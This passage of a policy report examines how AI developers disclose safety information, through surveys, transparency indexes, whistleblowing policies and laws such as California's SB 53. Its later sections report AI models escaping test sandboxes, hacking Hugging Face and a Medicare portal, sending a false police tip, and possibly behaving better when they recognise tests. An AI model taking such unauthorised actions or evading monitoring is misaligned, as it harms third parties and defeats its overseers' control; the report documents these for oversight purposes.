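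The trust is supposed to guard against this, since its trustees don't profit from the company's growth. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that its members look better qualified to oversee an ordinary company than to judge AI safety. Trusts and boards like this also have a poor record. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on bodies that can override a company's investors to protect its mission. Only three for-profit businesses have had one: Ben & Jerry's, which ended in conflict with its parent company; OpenAI, whose board briefly removed its chief executive in 2023; and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to predict what will happen at Anthropic, but they give little reason to rely on the trust alone.

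The argument for founder control is much stronger for decisions, such as whether to delay a release, than for withholding information. Anthropic's founders could publish how often they had paused a release without risking their seats or giving shareholders any power to reverse those decisions.

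## Questionnaires and scorecards sent to AI developers

Anyone can send a company questions, no matter who controls its shareholder votes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has surveyed AI developers since 2024 and grades them in its AI Safety Index. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford University have scored developers on how much they disclose. In the latest edition of each project, just over half of the companies supplied answers.

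### Who answers the AI Safety Index survey

The first survey had 85 questions, on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to keeping very advanced AI under human control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute cut the next survey to 33 questions, and more companies answered.

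| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 2 (xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 (OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai) |

The response rate fell from 63% to 56% in the latest edition only because the institute added the French developer Mistral, which did not answer. Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped, so the number of answers stayed the same. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have never answered. With nine companies, each one changes the rate by 11 points, so the names of the companies that did not answer are more useful than the percentage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named all four.

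### What the survey found out

The 2026 survey, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), had 16 questions on whistleblowing and nine on safety frameworks, research teams and emergency plans. Another six covered outside testing before a model's release, and three covered the company's own use of the model. Companies had about six weeks to reply. Three of the most useful questions were, in substance:

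- Did the company release the same version of the model that it had tested?
- Did outside testers finish before or after staff across the company began using the model?
- If tests show that a model is too dangerous to release under the company's own safety framework, does a written policy require the company to tell the authorities?

OpenAI answered that outside testers had finished testing only after broad internal use, and that it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone. Both answers were specific and unflattering. The institute's reviewers cited the first answer when they argued that nobody had properly examined the risks of that internal use.

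Google DeepMind disclosed making "very minor" changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model between testing and release, which the model card summary had not mentioned. It said it gives more detail in its full reports on models it considers new. But it selected the multiple-choice option for companies that described all further changes in the model's documentation. Anyone who counted the selected options without reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that the company had documented these changes.

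Many other answers gave little new information. The institute asked which of five emergency measures each company had in place, including a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours and a live drill in the past year. Z.ai gave the most complete answer by selecting all five, but outsiders have no way to check it. Anthropic chose "Other" and linked to its own documents. OpenAI described its arrangements at some length and gave an example that was already public, but did not say whether it had held a drill. Google DeepMind and Meta left the question blank.

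The survey's instructions also allow companies to skip questions that are "difficult/inconvenient". Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing section, replying that nothing had changed since the year before. The institute publishes all responses, so readers can at least see what each company left out. In the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) wrote that the five companies had provided "critical new information to the public". The answers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind support this, though they make up a small part of the whole.

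The institute has made some mistakes in presenting the answers. Google DeepMind's reply about Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to appear in OpenAI's column as well, so readers can't tell how OpenAI answered. Google DeepMind also said it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the reviewers' grading sheet lists the work as still in progress. The reviewers also received the original answers.

### How answers and silence affect the grades

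Seven outside experts read the survey responses along with public documents, test results and press reports. They grade companies in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. In the first edition, a company that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step, such as from B to B-, in the area covering transparency. A step is worth about a third of a point on a scale that runs to 4.3, and transparency was one area of six, so the penalty lowered a company's overall score by only about 0.06.

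Answering the survey is now one of ten indicators under "information sharing", and each reviewer decides how much weight to give it. Its effect on the grades is hard to see. In 2026 Z.ai answered and got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI, which did not answer. Meta's grade rose from D- to D+ when it first answered, while Z.ai's fell from C- to D although it had answered both times.

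| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Answered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

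All five companies that answered rank above the four that did not. But in 2024 the two that answered ranked fourth and fifth out of six, so answering doesn't guarantee a good grade. Developers with more to report are probably more willing to answer.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition after it stopped answering. Its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D, which explains about a third of the fall in its overall score, and the survey is only a small part of that grade. Reviewers had other reasons to mark xAI down, including reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

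### Whether the grades reward paperwork

Critics of the index can cite Anthropic, whose results suggest that a developer can weaken its most important promise and still get a better grade if it documents the rest thoroughly. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pause commitment in February 2026 "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Reviewers had judged the framework the most detailed of those published.

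The institute's reviewers also look at what companies do. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The index also includes safety tests run by outsiders and a record of serious incidents. However, the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and must assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare.

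The reviewers are not neutral about the industry either. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. Another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a campaign group that publicised an open letter criticising OpenAI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This measures agreement with a campaign rather than how safely the company works.

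The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and asked them to grade against fixed standards instead of ranking companies against each other. It publishes the evidence they used but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two severe reviewers pulled a company's average down. Publishing the grades without the reviewers' names would reveal this. A reader who distrusts the reviewers can ignore the grades and still use the companies' answers.

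### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's index avoids some of these problems because its researchers claim to measure only disclosure. It covers foundation models, large general-purpose models that people can adapt for many uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, explains that the researchers score each company on 100 indicators. For example, a company gets a point if it discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data.

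| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched for it themselves | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers prepared six | 40 |

The first two editions of the index used the same indicators, but researchers searched public documents for the first, while companies prepared reports for the second. Some of the 21-point rise may therefore reflect public information that the researchers had missed. The reports could also include facts that companies had never published. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so most of the rise probably came from new disclosures. That is a much larger gain than the AI Safety Index survey appears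 to have produced, but the 2024 average covers only companies that were willing to prepare a report.

The 2025 average is even harder to compare. Stanford added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use their models and how companies monitor that use. It also made several older indicators stricter. Suppose a company met 58 of the 100 indicators in 2024, and Stanford then replaced 30 indicators, including 25 that the company had met. The company still meets 33 of the remaining 70 but only seven of the 30 new ones, so its score falls to 40 although it has not withdrawn any information.

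The group of companies also changed, since Stanford scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time in 2025. Adding these four doesn't fully explain the fall. If the other nine had averaged 58 again, all four newcomers would have had to score zero to bring the overall average down to 40. Either the returning companies disclosed less, or the new indicators were harder for them to meet.

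*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* concludes that the earlier progress "has deteriorated". *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Falls that large make it plausible that these companies became more secretive, but the scores don't show by how much because some of the indicators changed. Stanford could find out by scoring both years on only the unchanged indicators, as the World Benchmarking Alliance did for human rights.

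Companies choose which questionnaires to answer. Google, OpenAI and Meta gave Stanford transparency reports in 2025 and answered the AI Safety Index survey in 2026. Anthropic also answered the survey, but according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford's researchers had to prepare the company's transparency report. They also prepared reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, the four companies that did not answer the 2026 survey. For these four, the index can only collect facts that are already public, which saves readers from having to search for them.

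Stanford's scorers can also have conflicts of interest. A researcher who co-wrote the 2025 index moved to Google, so a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

A narrower demand can be easier to judge. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit founded in Berlin, asked AI companies to publish their policies on how staff can report wrongdoing. More than 35 people and organisations signed the demand. AIWI's *AI Companies* specified that each company should publish the complete document, including whom it protects, what they can report, how the company investigates and when they can go to outsiders. AIWI also asked for data on how well these reporting systems work.

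When AIWI launched its campaign, five of the six companies it targeted had not published a whistleblowing policy, according to the announcement, *Call on AI Companies*. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy only after a public outcry over agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. AIWI argued that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, including the chip equipment maker ASML, publish theirs. The Information reported that one unnamed AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

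By June 2026, only Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy. The campaign may have helped, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had recommended the same step to Anthropic earlier that July. The published policy covers breaches of Anthropic's safety framework. In its 2026 survey response, the company said it also has an "internal whistleblowing policy" covering violations of the law and other company rules. It therefore seems to have published the narrower of its two policies.

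Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was not public. When the institute asked why in its survey, Meta replied that staff could read the policy and that its code of conduct contained a summary, but did not explain why nobody else could read the full document.

The two published policies gave the public new information, and critics have used it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's policy included little detail about specific protections, and that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January. The company later told the Future of Life Institute that staff could also report to the board or to an independent third party.

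The request for results has been less successful. When the campaign began, none of the major AI companies published data on how their whistleblowing systems performed. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies scored at or near zero on checking the quality of these systems. Outsiders can therefore read a company's published policy without knowing whether anyone has used it or what happened to those who did.

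### The open letter to OpenAI

On August 4, 2025, more than 100 AI experts, former OpenAI staff, public figures and campaign groups published an open letter to OpenAI (Encode, 2025). OpenAI began as a non-profit and was restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation. The signatories asked seven questions about the change. One was whether the company would keep its legal duty to put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit (Futurism, *Demand and Deliver*).

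The letter gained more than 10,000 signatures. Fifteen days after its release, OpenAI had legal papers served on Tyler Johnston, whose group, The Midas Project, had helped to organise it, at his home. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a summary of a press report, presents this as retaliation. The timing alone doesn't prove that, because OpenAI was also fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk and had other reasons to look into its critics. But small organisations may hesitate to question a company if they expect to need a lawyer afterwards.

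OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October, less than three months after the letter. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a group that also helped to organise the letter, found substantial improvements on the original plan, though many of its concerns remained. Most of the improvements were conditions set by state attorneys general, who can sue OpenAI if it ignores those conditions. The public therefore learned a good deal about the new structure, but there is little sign that the letter was the reason. The attorneys general had been examining the plan anyway, and OpenAI had much more reason to satisfy them than to satisfy the signatories.

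One condition requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. The first report was due soon, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The group saw early signs that the non-profit was overseeing the business less closely than intended under the agreements, but said much of the information needed to judge this was still not public.

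## Government question lists and disclosure laws for AI developers

Governments have also sent AI developers lists of questions, which at first had no legal force. In September 2023 the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies. Just over two years later, California began requiring the largest developers to publish theirs.

### The UK's request before the Bletchley summit

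The UK government wanted AI companies' policies on record before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it asked about: how companies manage risk as models become more capable, how they test models, what they tell governments and users, how they protect model weights, how outsiders can report flaws, how people can recognise AI-generated material, what safety research they do, how they prevent misuse, and how they check their training data.

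All seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) answered within about a month. Private question lists rarely get a reply from every company, but their senders, unlike a government, can't regulate the companies or invite them to a summit.

The government published the answers on October 27, along with a guide to good practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then scored six of the companies, all except Inflection, against 42 practices in the guide. The 15 researchers gave two points for each practice a company met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, so a company with 42 maybes would have scored 50%.

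| Company | Score | Where it lost most points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Managing risk as models become more capable |
| Microsoft | 75% | Managing risk as models become more capable |
| OpenAI | 74% | Managing risk as models become more capable |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Protecting model weights and preventing misuse |

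The scores partly reflect how well each company filled in the form. Anthropic seems to have thought the training data question was about its users' data, and Amazon wrote less than the others. The companies also answered before the UK government published its guide, in which it wrote that they were "best placed to determine" which practices applied to them. A low score therefore didn't mean that a company had broken a rule.

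The review's most useful finding was that only Anthropic had published a policy on what it would do as its models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's, which was unfinished. The review also found that none of the six companies followed the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly. Google DeepMind and Meta still left a question on that subject blank in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

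MIRI, a research institute that expects very advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, called most of the government's questions "fine asks" in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), but objected that the government had not asked for independent risk assessments.

### The G7 questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of their Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, which advises mostly wealthy governments, opened a questionnaire for developers to report how they follow the code. Its seven sections cover identifying risks; managing them; publishing information about models; governance and incidents; labelling AI-generated content; safety research; and benefits to society.

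Twenty organisations filed answers in the first round, which the OECD published that April. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not file. Anyone can read the answers for free, but the OECD doesn't grade or audit them.

In its own analysis later that year, the OECD found that few organisations apart from the largest technology companies used tools such as watermarks to identify AI-generated content. Comparing the answers in this way shows how common a practice is, but they are much less informative about any particular model. Most of the questions are about how an organisation works in general, so a developer can describe its testing at length without reporting any results.

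### Letters from senators and attorneys general

In July 2024 five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent a list of questions to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One question was whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. It had made the promise a year earlier, when it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It had since disbanded the team.

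OpenAI replied within about ten days. It said it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the whole company over several years, which is broader than most readers of the original announcement would have understood. It didn't say how much it had used so far. OpenAI also said it would give a US government institute early access to its next model, and signed an agreement with the institute a month later. The senators deserve little credit for this, because OpenAI and the institute were already in talks.

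Unlike individual senators, state attorneys general can force a company to answer questions by issuing a subpoena, which the company can challenge in court but can't ignore. In August 2026, a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that California served its own on September 30.

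### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million the year before (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, warned that a fixed computing threshold could miss smaller models trained more efficiently, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 only partly addresses this problem, because a state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year but only legislators can adopt them.

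SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. But the law sets no minimum standard for what a company promises. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment the month after the law took effect.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risks, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

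Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to it within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies.

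Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule would have required Meta to reveal much more about its India assessment.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face hack. Most of the definition covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped. One might argue that a hacking test is not designed to elicit an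 escape, but the law leaves developers plenty of room to decide that they have nothing to report.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, which makes missing incidents a serious flaw.

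### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like SB 53, the act reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

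The two laws still differ in important ways. New York developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Those rules could let New York fill gaps without passing another law. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026).

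The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, even for open models that are exempt from some other duties. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it has no revenue test.

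A code of practice sets out how developers can meet those rules. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Developers that signed the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only if that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

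| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Published | Safety framework and test summaries | Safety framework and model reports | Training data summary and, under the code, some safety summaries |
| Officials only | Incidents within 15 days, and risks of internal use | Incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports, and incidents within 2 to 15 days |
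| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines can be much larger. A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined $1.5 billion in the EU, the same as the maximum for 1,500 violations in California. However, the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

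The EU's code also covers more incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face hack would probably have counted. OpenAI would then have had five days to tell the AI Office, but the code would not have required the company to tell the public.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and the company's statements about safety. The suit relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to reach the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But the state can also ask the court to take away OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and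 order the company to change its practices.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If those figures are right, the state learned of roughly three times as many incidents as the public did, and readers can learn little from a voluntary count unless they know what the company left out.

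No court has ruled on the allegations yet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the hack. The point is fair, because a developer that publishes nothing gives prosecutors less to quote. If only the companies that disclose incidents end up in court, others will be tempted not to disclose theirs.

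### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against these laws in December 2025, just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law, but it can't repeal the law.

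The Federal Communications Commission has also opened an inquiry that could lead it to try to override state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, the agency's argument relies on a 1996 telecommunications statute, and California opposes the inquiry.

Congress could override the state laws much more securely. A June 2026 House draft by a Republican and a Democrat would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would replace state AI laws but give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive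 AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

SB 53 therefore remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. If Congress replaced them with a federal law that had no reporting duties, the public would have less information than it has now. Officials would need far better information than California collects if the federal law let them block a release.

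### The same question as a request and as a legal duty

All these lists and laws cover how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2023 the UK let companies decide how much to say. The OECD's questionnaire requests a description of their methods but doesn't require results for each model. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their results whenever they release a new frontier model. The EU's code requires more detail, enough for officials to judge the tests, but most of it is not made public.

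The answers changed a lot before SB 53 took effect. At the time of the 2023 review, only Anthropic had a policy on managing more dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including all six from that review. Many of them were keeping a promise that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more companies made the same promise later, so at least eight of the 20 had not published a policy by the end of 2025.

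Publishing a policy did not stop companies from weakening it. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances, KQED reports. SB 53 may encourage this, because a company can now be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, and it would have put pressure on companies to weaken their promises without any law.

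A voluntary survey can still obtain facts that the law does not require developers to publish. For example, OpenAI admitted to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had ended only after broad internal use. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not when they finished. The summaries of risks from internal use could naturally include that information, but the public never sees them.

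### Did voluntary lists prepare the ground for law or delay it?

There is a fairly strong case that government question lists made later disclosure laws easier to pass. Much of what California's SB 53 requires resembles the UK's 2023 list, including policies for managing more capable models, testing, securing weights and reporting problems. By the time legislators debated the bill, most of the large developers already had a framework, so they could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. Anthropic endorsed the bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus for requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, even as governments have become less interested in safety.

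Critics can reply that companies used voluntary commitments to argue against binding ones. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Federal policy still favours voluntary commitments. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

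If the question lists delayed disclosure laws, the delay was short compared with the time it took for laws to cover CDP's climate questions. SB 53 took effect 26 months after the UK published the companies' answers.

A stronger version of the criticism is that the lists led to a weaker law. SB 1047 would have held developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and several state bills then focused on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies also weakened SB 53. Legislators who settle for transparency mostly require companies to publish documents that the better companies already write.

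But voluntary disclosure does not seem to have been the main reason for the veto. Newsom said that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. And the companies would have lobbied against liability even if nobody had sent them a questionnaire.

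## What published answers left out: METR's review and the 2026 incidents

The public can't compare what developers publish with the risk summaries that California receives in confidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, can make a similar comparison for Anthropic, because it has read unpublished versions of the company's risk reports.

### METR's review of October 20

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with some passages removed. The company argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

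Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on the internal version of the report. For a review in March, METR (2026) had also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

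A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough and nobody stops it. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, so their agreement may not apply to Anthropic's next model, which is meant to be more capable.

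METR also found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. One difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has a good reason to keep such examples private, since they could help someone evade the monitoring, but leaving them out also made the company look better. Readers of the review at least learn that the public version was too flattering, while those who read Meta's four-page India summary could not tell what the missing text would have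 changed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August report also covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to keep control. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version expressed less certainty. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the internal measures.

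The public statement was probably accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

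On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with extensive access to the company's data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms allowed METR to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

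Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR saw much less information for that review. Evaluators who see more will want to publish more that the company considers secret, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

Access can also help reviewers find simple mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey question as a negative answer. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

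### When the incidents became public

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their models acted on real computer systems without permission. The table gives the dates for four of them.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Those affected knew | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters an outside system during a hacking test | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
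| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | By September | September | By September 23 |
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | July | Days later | By the end of July | By the end of July |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | October 9 |

The dates for the Medicare portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, come partly from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The false tip, about an unsolved murder, did little damage because the police website had marked it as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

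The January incident went undetected longest. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three other cases of unauthorised access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. But the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, and then found the January incident. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

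Another incident became public because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, ran the test instead of the developer. The institute was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 model could hack. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23.

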